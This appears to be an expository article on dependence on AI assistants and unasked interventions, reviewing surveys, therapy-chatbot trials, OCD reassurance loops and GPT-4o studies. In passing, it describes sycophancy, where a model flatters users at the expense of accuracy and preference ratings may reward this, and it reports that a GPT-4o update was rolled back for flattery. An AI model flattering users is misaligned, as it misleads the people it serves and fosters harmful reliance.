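# Dependence on AI help, and AI systems that intervene without being asked

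## What dependence on help means, and when help counts as unasked

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that reply in ordinary language to whatever a person types. People use them for code, homework and letters, and some also bring them private troubles, such as quarrels, sleepless nights or problems in a marriage. This help can harm people in two ways. They may come to need the assistant for things they could once handle themselves, or the assistant may step in where they did not want it to. Psychologists described both harms in help between people long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

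Suppose Hannah has quarrelled with her sister over the care of their father, and the two have not spoken for a week. She describes the quarrel to an assistant and types, "Help me write to her." The assistant could write a message that is ready to send. It could instead ask what she wants her sister to know, leave the writing to her, and point out that her draft opens with an accusation. Or it could reply that she seems anxious and that the problem may be how she handles conflict.

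Hannah relies on the assistant whether she sends its finished message or works out her own with its prompting. Reliance means using an assistant's help in place of one's own effort or another person's help, and it is neither good nor bad in itself. It becomes dependence when she finds it hard to stop, or when it leaves her less able or less willing to manage without the assistant. Either condition can occur without the other, so a person may feel unable to stop using the assistant yet still be able to write a good letter without it, or may feel no pull towards it and discover, when the service fails, that she no longer knows how to begin. Dependence erodes self-sufficiency, which is the ability to handle a kind of problem without the assistant, alone or with other people. Hannah is still self-sufficient in this sense if she rings a friend for advice.

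The remark about Hannah's anxiety is an unasked intervention, meaning any step the user did not request, such as comfort, a diagnosis, advice, an action or an alert to someone else. Requested help is help the user asked for, in the form she asked for. The distinction depends on what she requested, not on whether the step does any good. Hannah may well be anxious, and she may be glad to have it pointed out. In an emergency, an unasked step could save her life, while a message she did ask for could ruin what is left of the friendship.

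It is not always clear whether someone has asked for help. If Hannah types only that her sister will not speak to her and she cannot sleep, she has asked for nothing in particular, and almost any reply involves a guess about what she wants. If she switched on a safety feature months ago, she consented in advance to its interventions, though she may have forgotten. And if she types "write it for me" and gets questions about her feelings instead, the coaching is help she did not request, even if it is good for her self-sufficiency. Measures against dependence often give users help they did not ask for. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes two that few users will have requested: reminders to take breaks in long sessions, and training that steers ChatGPT towards encouraging contact with other people when a user seems emotionally reliant on it.

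### Handing over a solution or equipping the person

The social psychologist Arie Nadler distinguished dependency-oriented help from autonomy-oriented help. Dependency-oriented help, such as the finished message, gives the recipient a full solution and tends to reflect the helper's assumption that she could not have found one herself. Autonomy-oriented help, such as the coaching, gives the recipient the tools or the method and leaves her to finish the job.

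Nadler's labels make full solutions sound worse than they are. Full solutions suit problems that are urgent, that will not come back, or that lie well beyond what the person could learn in the time. If Hannah has to answer a lawyer's letter by tomorrow morning, in legal language she will never need again, a lesson in drafting would not help her much. Teaching her to handle a problem herself makes more sense when it recurs and she can already partly handle it. Hannah will presumably have a sister for decades, and having apologies written for her will not prepare her to talk to her sister in person. Her own wishes also count, since she may know how to write the letter and simply be tired.

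Nadler also treated helping as a relation of status. A helper who keeps supplying solutions keeps the higher status, and a recipient who thinks herself capable may resent it. This is one reason even good help can hurt when the recipient didn't ask for it. Teachers address this with scaffolding, which means giving help as hints or partial steps and reducing it as the person becomes able to do the task. The reduction is easy to leave out. An assistant that coached Hannah through every message for five years at the same level of detail would not have been scaffolding, even though it gave hints. Therapists face a similar problem in therapeutic dependency, where a patient depends on the helper for emotional relief or for handling personal problems. They limit it partly by agreeing in advance when treatment will end.

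### What a rating of one answer can register

Whether an assistant writes the message for the user or coaches them to write it depends partly on how its developers trained it. Much of that training uses people's ratings of answers.

1. A person sees a request with two possible answers and marks the better one. The rater may be a paid contractor or an ordinary user.
2. Engineers use many such comparisons to train a preference model, a second model that gives any answer a score. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split; a lead of two points predicts that A wins about 88% of the time.
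3. The engineers then adjust the assistant, in many small steps, so that it produces answers with higher scores. The preference model stands in for the raters, who could never read so many.

For Hannah's request, a rater compares a warm, finished message with three searching questions and marks one of them within a minute or two. If Hannah turns out, after her fourth quarrel of the winter, to be unable to write to her sister alone, the score can't reflect that. It depends only on the conversation so far and the answer, and her state in six weeks is neither an input to the preference model nor part of the label it learned from. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of what people prefer on the spot. A thoughtful rater could mark the finished message down for fear of its later effects, but the rating would then record only her guess about them.

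The same gap allows sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, because flattery pleases users immediately and harms them later. If ratings did produce dependence, they would contain no sign of it, though none of this proves that they do.

Developers do not train on such preferences alone. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal replies to mental-health prompts and grade the model's own replies, and it used detailed guides to good answers. This adds professional judgment about what tends to go wrong later, but the clinicians still largely judged one reply at a time, and they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that most safety evaluations also check one reply at a time, whereas a supportive reply that is harmless alone can be part of a problem when a hundred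 like it all encourage withdrawal from other people. On a page about context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI calls recognising risk "that only becomes clear over time" a difficult, long-term challenge.

Researchers have to follow the same people for weeks to see an effect that takes weeks to develop. To show that the assistant caused the effect, they also need a randomised trial, an experiment that assigns people to conditions by chance, because people who rely on chatbots differ from people who do not.

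### How many people bring their troubles to a chatbot

Nguyen and colleagues cite recent American surveys estimating that 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Fewer adults, 4%, use them for companionship.

Young adults report much more. A study published in *JAMA Network Open* on 30 November 2026 covered 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. According to HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026), 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once, and 27% had done so in the past month. Only 3.6% did so daily, according to PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026). Daily use is probably the better indicator of dependence, since asking a single question about panic attacks is reliance at most.

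It is harder to establish that the habit is growing. 24tv.ua's *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів*, a Ukrainian news report on the same study, compares the 34.1% with earlier estimates of 22.2% for 2024 and 24.1% for 2025. But 22.2% is also the share that Psychiatric Times' *Quantifying Generative AI Use for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (2025) gives for 18- to 21-year-olds in an earlier survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. If the 2024 figure comes from that survey, the comparison mixes age groups and questionnaires, and some of the apparent rise may come from those differences. In the earlier survey, 92.7% of those who had sought advice found it somewhat or very helpful. This is encouraging, but it is the users' own judgement of the advice and has the same limits as a rating.

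People in distress turn to chatbots more than others do. According to UA.News' *47% with severe distress sought AI support*, Dorit Hadar Shoval and Elad Refua surveyed 584 Israeli users of general-purpose AI and found that 29.3% had sought emotional or mental-health help from it at least once. Among those in severe distress the share was 47%, but that group had only 66 people. In the American study, according to 24tv.ua, recent users had 2.29 times the odds of clinically significant depressive symptoms. Neither survey can establish whether distress leads people to chatbots or chatbots deepen distress, though distress leading people to chatbots seems likely to explain at least part of the link.

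The American survey offers mixed evidence on whether these users replace people with software. HealthDay reports that recent users were 50% more likely than others to have sought advice from friends and 63% more likely to have sought it from family, but no more likely to have seen a professional. The figures for friends and family are not what one would expect if chatbots were simply replacing them. However, the survey covers only one point in time, and people who talk about their troubles a great deal may do so with both people and chatbots.

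Surveys record only what people remember and are willing to admit. OpenAI has its users' conversations, and in October 2025 it published estimates of how often they contain signs of serious trouble.

| Sign in ChatGPT conversations | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
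| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (a wider category that includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |

Even a tiny share of AI users can be a large number of people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If the ChatGPT share of 0.15% held for all of them, that would be just over a million people.

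OpenAI produced its figures by writing definitions of each kind of sign, having outside clinicians review them, and using a detection system to flag matching conversations in real traffic. Its guide to emotional reliance lists signs such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations, so fondness alone should not count. The company calls the results initial estimates that may change materially. Because such cases are rare, even a small error rate can distort the estimates. If 15 of 10,000 users were truly attached in this way, a detector that caught all 15 but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest would flag about ten more people, giving a rate of 0.25% instead of 0.15%. A detector that never flagged anyone wrongly but missed half the real cases would give half the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and says it tolerates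 some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it does not publish the error rates that readers would need to correct the estimates.

The three groups also overlap, so their shares cannot be added together. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anything, because any population of that size includes people with psychosis and people planning suicide. A weekly share also does not show how long people stay in a group. The 0.15% may be the same people every week or different people from week to week, and only the same people recurring would look much like dependence.

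### "Addiction", "attachment" and "dependence"

Researchers disagree about what to call the people at the far end of that range, and each term implies different claims about the evidence. In psychology, attachment means more than affection. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, lists the four functions that classic attachment theory requires: the person wants to stay close to the figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers on separation. Addiction requires instead that the person has lost control over the habit, that it crowds out the rest of their life, or that they persist despite real harm.

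*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the human–computer interaction conference CHI, makes the fullest case for "addiction". The researchers searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments about addictive chatbot use and kept 334 entries in which people described their own. They propose that chatbots, like a genie, give users exactly what they want for almost no effort. They compared the reported symptoms with a standard model of behavioural addiction, the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components. Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. In 109, the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts; in 63, it conflicted with work, study or other parts of life; in 45, the person had tried to cut down and failed; and in 38, stopping brought on bad feelings. One user reported physical chest pain when doing anything other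 than chatting.

These accounts are striking, and they are good evidence that something is wrong, but they are weaker evidence of a disorder. Shen and colleagues found the entries by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so the sample was likely to contain the language of addiction and cannot show how common the problem is. Cohen, in *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more*, notes that the material comes only from Reddit and that no clinician assessed anyone. Tolerance, the need for ever more of the activity and one of Griffiths's six components, is not among the symptoms the researchers tabulated. Conflict with the rest of life, arguably the most important component, appears in fewer than a fifth of all 334 entries, although some posters may have experienced it without mentioning it.

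Most people in the sample also used chatbots differently from Hannah. The two largest groups were people absorbed in fictional roleplay (125 entries) and people with a chatbot friend or lover (86). Only 13 entries involved compulsive question-and-answer use, and only five in the companion group named free therapy as the draw. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who bring a chatbot problems to solve.

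Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors made the opposing case in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* late in 2026. They reviewed 12 studies of social robots and chatbots and concluded, as Dolan reports, that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Impram objects that researchers use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for very different experiences, and says that one should look at what a study measured before accepting its label. But the review is narrative, not exhaustive, the records of its original database search did not survive, and it covers work only up to 2025, before the CHI paper appeared.

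The two sides contradict each other less than their language suggests. One can accept both that some people cannot stop and are suffering for it, and that nobody has yet shown a separate disorder with known boundaries. Dongwook Yoon, the senior author at CHI, says in Cohen's article that some researchers deny the issue is real, but a researcher can doubt the diagnosis without denying the distress. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (UBC News, 2026), from Yoon's own university, acknowledges that AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis. Shen and colleagues worry that real problems will go undiagnosed, while their critics worry that ordinary habits will be treated as illnesses. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) also favours an addiction framework, but it is a viewpoint article that proposes the framework without testing it.

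"Dependence" implies less, which is a reason to prefer it, but researchers use it loosely too. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 studies of problematic AI use. Some treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, while others distinguished them. One study presented as being about reliance dealt with emotional bonding, and one on "problematic use" dealt with plagiarism. Nearly all the studies used questionnaires, mostly at a single point in time, and more than half recruited university students.

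The meaning of a high score on such a questionnaire depends on its items. Kasturiratna and Hartanto's 15-item AI Attachment Scale, described in the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, covers felt closeness, use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Someone could score high on closeness and still live perfectly well without the chatbot. Hours of use are no better a guide to dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* observes that the same amount of use can be casual enjoyment for one person and the main way of managing distress for another.

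Users may mean something else by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, yet as a group they did not score as dependent on existing scales. They meant that they constantly used chatbots, for efficiency, to do tasks they could have done themselves, and they described their abilities weakening as a result. Their median answer was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 when asked whether they used chatbots to manage their feelings. Questionnaires that borrow from addiction research measure craving and preoccupation, so they can miss people who complain that they no longer write their own emails.

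Reading the conversations avoids some of this. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, and looked separately for emotional overreliance and for harm. They define overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy, which is close to dependence as defined above. They found overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and visible harm in 10.5%, so overreliance is a poor proxy for harm. But the donors were volunteers, and among those in the wider dataset whose files had usable dates, the median chat history spanned about a tenth of a day, which is very little time to observe anyone becoming dependent.

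A transcript or questionnaire can at best show that a person finds it hard to stop using the assistant. Finding out whether she has become less able to manage alone requires observing her performance, since people often judge their own poorly. To test whether Hannah can still write to her sister, someone would have to take the assistant away and see what she writes.

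## Therabot, a chatbot built to treat depression and anxiety

The best-known evidence that an AI system can relieve psychological distress comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to do some of a therapist's work. Therabot is generative, meaning it composes each reply, whereas older therapy chatbots mostly picked from prewritten ones. The people in its trial had signed up for treatment, so the help they got was largely requested. Dependence is the harder question, because people might reasonably be slow to give up a treatment that works and is available at any hour.

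The psychiatry researcher Nicholas Jacobson told Tomasi (2025), in *Can AI Chatbots Help With Mental Health Treatment?*, that his team developed Therabot over five and a half years and that more than 100 people put in over 100,000 hours. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), the team made its own training set, which followed current best practice in psychotherapy and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). In CBT, people learn to question the thoughts and change the habits that keep a problem going.

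Clinicians monitored Therabot's responses during the trial, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as talk of suicide, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. The results therefore apply to a supervised chatbot, and the researchers warn that generative systems without clinicians' oversight can be dangerous to someone in a crisis.

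In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe recruiting 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and screening them into three groups: major depression, generalised anxiety, and high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list, with access after eight weeks. Because the researchers did the screening, the trial tested Therabot's ability to treat these conditions, not to diagnose them. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review of the field, points out that the third group was at raised risk and had no established disorder, although Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) refers to people diagnosed with an eating disorder.

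The table gives the average change in symptom scores since the start of the trial, as the team reported in the journal *NEJM AI* in March 2025. Each condition has its own scale, so changes cannot be compared across conditions.

| Symptoms | Week | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 4 | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| Depression | 8 | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |
| Anxiety | 4 | −2.32 | −0.13 | 2.19 |
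| Anxiety | 8 | −3.18 | −1.11 | 2.07 |
| Eating and weight concerns | 4 | −9.83 | −1.66 | 8.17 |
| Eating and weight concerns | 8 | −10.23 | −3.70 | 6.53 |

The team estimates these gaps at 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, about what good psychotherapy achieves against a waiting list. The numbers in most headlines are larger. Dartmouth gives average falls of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in eating concerns, but those are falls within the Therabot group, not differences from the waiting list. People on the waiting list also improved without the chatbot, and by week eight their depression scores had fallen more than half as much as the Therabot group's.

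Participants used Therabot for a little over six hours on average, which Dartmouth equates with about eight therapy sessions. They also rated their working alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. In 1979, the psychologist Edward Bordin divided this alliance into three parts: agreement on goals, agreement on the tasks for reaching them, and an emotional bond. No group in the trial saw a human therapist, so the comparison uses patients' ratings from other studies.

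### What the waiting list leaves open

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list can show that people do better with the chatbot than without it over the same weeks, but not why. The Therabot group also got daily prompts to use the app, felt that somebody was paying attention, and knew they had been assigned the new treatment. Everyone reported their own symptoms. People on the waiting list knew they weren't being treated yet, and someone who expects treatment in two months may put off other steps. When Toshi Furukawa and colleagues pooled trials of psychotherapy for depression in 2014, people on waiting lists fared worse than people who were simply left untreated. If the same thing happened here, the differences in the table are somewhat too large.

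This problem is common in the field. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, the plan for a review of such trials, notes that researchers often compare a highly engaging chatbot with a minimal alternative, which could bias their estimates.

The Dartmouth team also did not measure dependence. Besides symptoms, it reported on use, acceptability and the therapeutic alliance, none of which can substitute for a measure of dependence. The six hours of use reflect compliance as much as attachment, because participants received a prompt every day. Researchers can ask users about dependence with a questionnaire. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey by Zhang and colleagues that classified 76% of 1,000 chatbot users as lightly to moderately dependent, though that figure is highly sensitive to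 the threshold for "light" dependence.

One result bears indirectly on dependence. The Therabot group's improvement held at week eight, a month after the planned treatment and its daily prompts ended. But a month is short, and the researchers did not test how participants coped with a new difficulty without the app.

### Larger trials, and one against ChatGPT

In a trial in Mexico, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026, *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*) gave half of 1,964 women with mild to severe distress free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI conversational agent trained on CBT techniques with a mood diary and guided exercises. The other half waited six months. Over that period the app improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, a smaller effect than the Therabot trial estimated, but in a sample nine times the size.

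Use of the app fell sharply, but the benefit lasted. In the first week 82% of the women with access used it; by two months 36% were active, and by six months fewer than 10%. Total use over the six months averaged 242 minutes. At three months, the economists held a second lottery to decide which of the women with access would keep it for another three months. Those who kept it used the app 39% more than those who lost it, but were no better off. The women with access practised the habits the app recommended, such as breathing exercises, sleep routines and setting boundaries, more than the control group did.

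Most people in this trial therefore got some benefit from the app and then stopped using it, which is close to the opposite of dependence. They also did not replace human help with the app. Access to it raised the likelihood of having attended psychotherapy in the previous month by 35%, mainly among the most distressed. However, the study did not use a dependence scale, and a few dozen women could have kept using the app every night without it showing in the averages. The control group was again on a waiting list.

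Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, compared Kai, a chatbot that runs inside WhatsApp or iMessage, with group therapy led by human therapists. They randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of Kai, weekly therapy in groups of about 20, or a waiting list. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, the Kai group ended about two points lower than either of the others. Average anxiety fell from 7.22 to 6.31 with Kai, and rose from 7.47 to 8.65 in group therapy and from 7.50 to 8.66 on the waiting list. More than half of Kai's lead therefore came from the other students getting worse. Group therapy did no more for anxiety than waiting did, which makes it a weak comparison for Kai on that measure. It did do better than the waiting list on depression, where Kai's advantage over group therapy was too small to pass the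 researchers' own threshold.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the trial. Anat Shoshani, who led it, is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. The researchers call the trial pre-registered, but they registered it on 12 May 2025, about a month after they began collecting data on 10 April. Another report, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, appears to describe the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a replication. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* describes Kai's gains as modest, which seems right.

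The 51 loneliest students spent about 124 minutes a week with Kai, compared with 61 minutes for the 71 least lonely, and the lonelier students' anxiety improved more. This could mean that help reached the people who needed it most, but dependence would look the same in its first three months. Shoshani and colleagues discuss the risk of dependence at some length and say they designed Kai's exercises to draw attention to the people in a user's life, but they report no measure of dependence that could distinguish between the two explanations. Three quarters of the Kai group wanted to keep using it after the trial, which could reflect either satisfaction or dependence.

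The Kai and Mindsurf results also differ on whether more use does more good. Students who sent Kai more messages improved more, but they chose how much to write, and people who feel a programme working tend to keep using it. The Mindsurf trial in Mexico randomly assigned who could continue, and continuing brought no further improvement. Random assignment makes the Mexican evidence stronger, at least for people who have already had an app for three months.

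None of these comparisons tests whether a purpose-built therapy chatbot works better than an ordinary one. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative chatbot built on solution-focused therapy, to plain ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with the questionnaires, neither significantly affected anxiety or well-being, and the two did not differ significantly. A pilot of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. If the result holds up, much of the benefit credited to careful therapeutic design in the waiting-list trials may come from having something responsive to write to. ChatGPT is also less supervised than the therapy chatbot, and far more people use it.

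### How therapists prepare patients to leave

Therapists have long worried about patients who can't leave therapy, so CBT is planned from the start to end. Therapist and patient first agree on goals concrete enough for both to tell when they have been met. Hannah, who had quarrelled with her sister, might aim to discuss their father's care on the telephone without hanging up. They also fix a number of sessions, often between 12 and 20. Between sessions, the patient practises in her own life what they worked on together. Towards the end, the sessions usually move further apart, and they write down what she will do when things go wrong again.

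Researchers have tested parts of this. In 2010 Nikolaos Kazantzis and colleagues pooled experiments that compared therapy with and without practice between sessions, and found that practice improved results by about half a standard deviation. Some evidence also supports ending therapy. In 2005 Steven Hollon and colleagues reported on depressed patients who had recovered well with cognitive therapy or medication and then stopped treatment. Within a year, 31% of the former therapy patients had relapsed, compared with 76% of those who had stopped medication. The therapy patients had at most three further sessions in that time, so they had apparently learned something they could use alone.

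Therapists do not try to prevent all dependence during treatment. Research on "care dependency" suggests that it has several parts that need not occur together. In developing a 2018 questionnaire for psychiatric outpatients, Naline Geurtzen and colleagues distinguished a submissive reliance on the therapist's judgement, a need for contact, and the feeling of having nowhere else to turn. A patient with a strong need for contact in the third week of a crisis may be doing what she should. Robert Bornstein's 2012 review of research on dependent people found that dependence has advantages, since they tend to seek help sooner when symptoms appear and to follow treatment more conscientiously. They also tend to use more care than others do.

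Some clinicians use this as a deliberate method. Daly and Mallinckrodt (2009) asked experienced therapists how they would treat a client who clings to other people. The therapists described allowing considerable closeness at first, so that the client would stay and feel safe enough to work, and then gradually expecting more independence. The early closeness makes sense only because the therapist later expects that independence. The approach rests more on clinical judgement than on tested fact, since nobody seems to have randomly assigned patients to rely more or less heavily on their therapists in the early weeks.

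A chatbot can easily copy some of these safeguards. The simplest is practice between sessions, and the Mexican women's breathing exercises and sleep routines suggest that it works without a therapist. Goals are harder to copy. Kai drew up an individual plan from an initial assessment, but somebody also has to notice when the user has reached the goal. A person who opens ChatGPT after a quarrel usually hasn't set a goal with it.

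Limiting or ending the use of these products conflicts with the constant access that makes them attractive. The Dartmouth researchers count unrestricted access among the three likely reasons for Therabot's success, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Kai's users had access at all hours for 12 weeks, were encouraged to use it at least three times a week, and received automatic reminders. Constant access is useful because anxiety comes and goes within hours, and a session next Tuesday can't help with a panic attack on Friday night. But with a weekly therapist, Hannah has to manage on her own between sessions, and some weeks she discovers that she can. If a helper is always available, she doesn't get the chance to find this out.

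Angelucci and colleagues point out that if most of the gain comes in the first weeks but revenue depends on continued use, a company earns only a fraction of the value it creates. They conclude that the market may supply too little of this care. Relying on continued use also gives a company a reason to keep people subscribed after they have stopped benefiting. Therapists who charge by the session have the same incentive, but they also have professional codes, supervisors and, in most cities, other patients waiting.

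### When each good answer makes things worse

Constant access to a chatbot is at worst unnecessary for most problems, but it can directly worsen obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have intrusive fears and feel driven to relieve them through acts such as washing, checking or asking for reassurance.

Suppose Omar, who has OCD, feels a bump on the drive home and wonders whether he has hit a cyclist. He describes the bump to an AI assistant, which replies that a collision would have been loud and would probably have marked the car, and that he almost certainly drove over a pothole. The answer is accurate and kind, and his fear drops within seconds.

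That relief makes him more likely to ask next time. If he had not asked, the fear would probably have faded by itself over the next hour or so, and he would have learned that he can bear not knowing. Instead he comes to believe that he was safe because he checked.

Later that evening he begins to wonder whether he described the bump wrongly. No reply can settle this doubt, because any reply depends on his description. He asks again with more detail, gets another sensible answer, and feels better for a shorter time. Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt demonstrated part of this mechanism in 2003 with healthy volunteers and a virtual gas stove. Checking the stove repeatedly made people trust their memory of it less, even though they remembered its state as accurately as people who had been checking something else.

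The standard treatment, exposure and response prevention, breaks the cycle at the point where the person asks for reassurance. Omar would drive the same road, feel the fear and agree not to check. Therapists also coach relatives to offer support instead of reassurance. They can say that they see how hard this is, and stay with him, without answering the question about the cyclist. Relatives also notice the fifth question and get tired of it, which is a crude safeguard. An assistant doesn't get tired, and in a new conversation it may have no record of the first four questions.

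A simple rule about help doesn't fit this case well. Every reply to Omar could earn a high rating, and a clinician who graded them one at a time might find no fault. An assistant that recognised the pattern and withheld reassurance would be replacing the help he requested with a piece of therapy he had not asked for. It would also sometimes be wrong, since plenty of people without OCD feel a bump and want to know what it was.

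### What Reddit users say about bond and dependence

Direct evidence that chatbots set off such loops is thin, and most of it comes from people's own accounts. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026), from Drexel University, has the largest collection. It started with 4.7 million posts in 47 mental-health forums on Reddit, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to August 2025. Keyword searches and language models narrowed these to 5,126 posts in which people described using AI for emotional support or therapy, or asked about it. Language models then labelled each post for features including its overall sentiment, the risks it mentioned, and Bordin's three parts of the alliance.

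In 7.6% of the posts, the writer used AI mainly to seek reassurance, often in connection with anxiety or OCD. These writers were more negative about AI than most, and complaints about loops of repeated reassurance were concentrated among them. Overall, 51% of posts mentioned a risk or limitation. The most common was addiction and dependence (14.1%), followed by worsening symptoms (11.7%). Writers raised dependence most often when they used AI for company.

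The study's main finding is that people who felt close to the chatbot were hardly more likely to be pleased with it, even though a good bond helps predict recovery in human therapy. Aghakhani and Rezapour measured how closely each part of the alliance was associated with positive or negative sentiment, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Agreement on tasks scored 0.93, agreement on goals 0.79, and the bond 0.12. Where a strong bond went with a negative view, the writers frequently described over-attachment. The researchers suggest that a bond without shared tasks and goals may lead to the kind of loop Omar was in.

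The low figure for the bond is more trustworthy than the high one for tasks. If someone writes that an assistant helped them cope, their post will tend to be labeled both "task aligned" and "positive", so the association of 0.93 may reflect little more than one statement being labeled twice. The labels are also not very reliable, especially those for the alliance. On a test set of 100 posts, the best model scored 0.78 out of 1 for identifying the bond and 0.64 for goals. People who post about AI in a mental-health forum may also have had unusually good or bad experiences with it.

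Only 1,280 posts in the study compared AI with human therapy. Of these, 639 called AI worse, 478 called it complementary and 163 called it better. Drexel University's popular summary of the study, *Drexel Study Reveals How People Use AI for Mental Health Support*, incorrectly says that most users see AI as a supplement to human therapy and not a substitute.

The University of Sussex's *AI therapy works best when you feel emotionally close to your chatbot* seems to contradict the paradox. It reports on feedback from 4,000 users of a mental-health app, among whom therapy succeeded more often when they had developed emotional intimacy with the AI therapist. The two findings can both be true. A therapy app supplies exercises and a purpose, so closeness there may keep people doing the exercises, whereas many of the Reddit writers had come for company. This explanation would fit the high alliance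 ratings in the Therabot trial. But the Sussex and Reddit studies both rely on what users chose to write at one moment, so neither shows whether closeness helped people recover or whether people who were recovering anyway grew fond of the app.

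## GPT-4o, emotional dependence in a month of use and after withdrawal

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT from May 2024 until August 2025. Many users found it unusually warm, sometimes excessively so. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update within days because it made the model flatter users. Researchers probably know more about emotional dependence on GPT-4o than on any other general-purpose model, partly because OpenAI studied it with outside academics and partly because the company later withdrew the model.

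### A trial with nine ways of using ChatGPT

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked adults in the United States to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Unlike the people in the Therabot trial, they had not signed up for treatment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers the 981 people who finished and their more than 300,000 messages. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's companion paper, reports that the team had recruited 2,539 people. Because so many dropped out, the groups may have differed systematically by the end.

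The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text only, a voice mode with a reserved, professional manner, or a voice mode with a livelier, more emotionally engaging manner. They also varied the topic. Some participants got a personal prompt every day, such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory. Others got a practical prompt, for instance about budgeting, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked. The three modes and three kinds of conversation made nine groups of about 109 people each.

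Participants reported on four outcomes through questionnaires. Each score is the average of a person's answers.

| Outcome | What participants reported | Range | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | How often they lacked company or felt left out | 1–4 | Start |
| Socialising | How many relatives and friends they saw, confided in or could ask for help | 0–5 | Start |
| Emotional dependence | Craving for the chatbot and distress without it, on a scale adapted from research on dependence between people | 1–5 | End of week 1 |
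| Problematic use | Preoccupation, loss of control and other signs taken from addiction research | 1–5 | End of week 1 |

The trial first measured dependence after seven days of use. People can hardly say whether they crave a chatbot they have only just begun to use, but if dependence grew mostly in those seven days, the trial would have missed that growth. Nobody tested whether participants were less able to handle their troubles without ChatGPT after a month of using it.

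### How the benefits of voice disappeared

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that, for a given amount of use, people with either voice mode were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people who typed. This advantage was smaller among people who used ChatGPT longer, especially with the reserved voice. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but also less dependent.

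Fang and colleagues later revised the paper as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). In this version they detect no significant effect of the assigned mode or kind of conversation, although people and the chatbot behaved differently across the groups.

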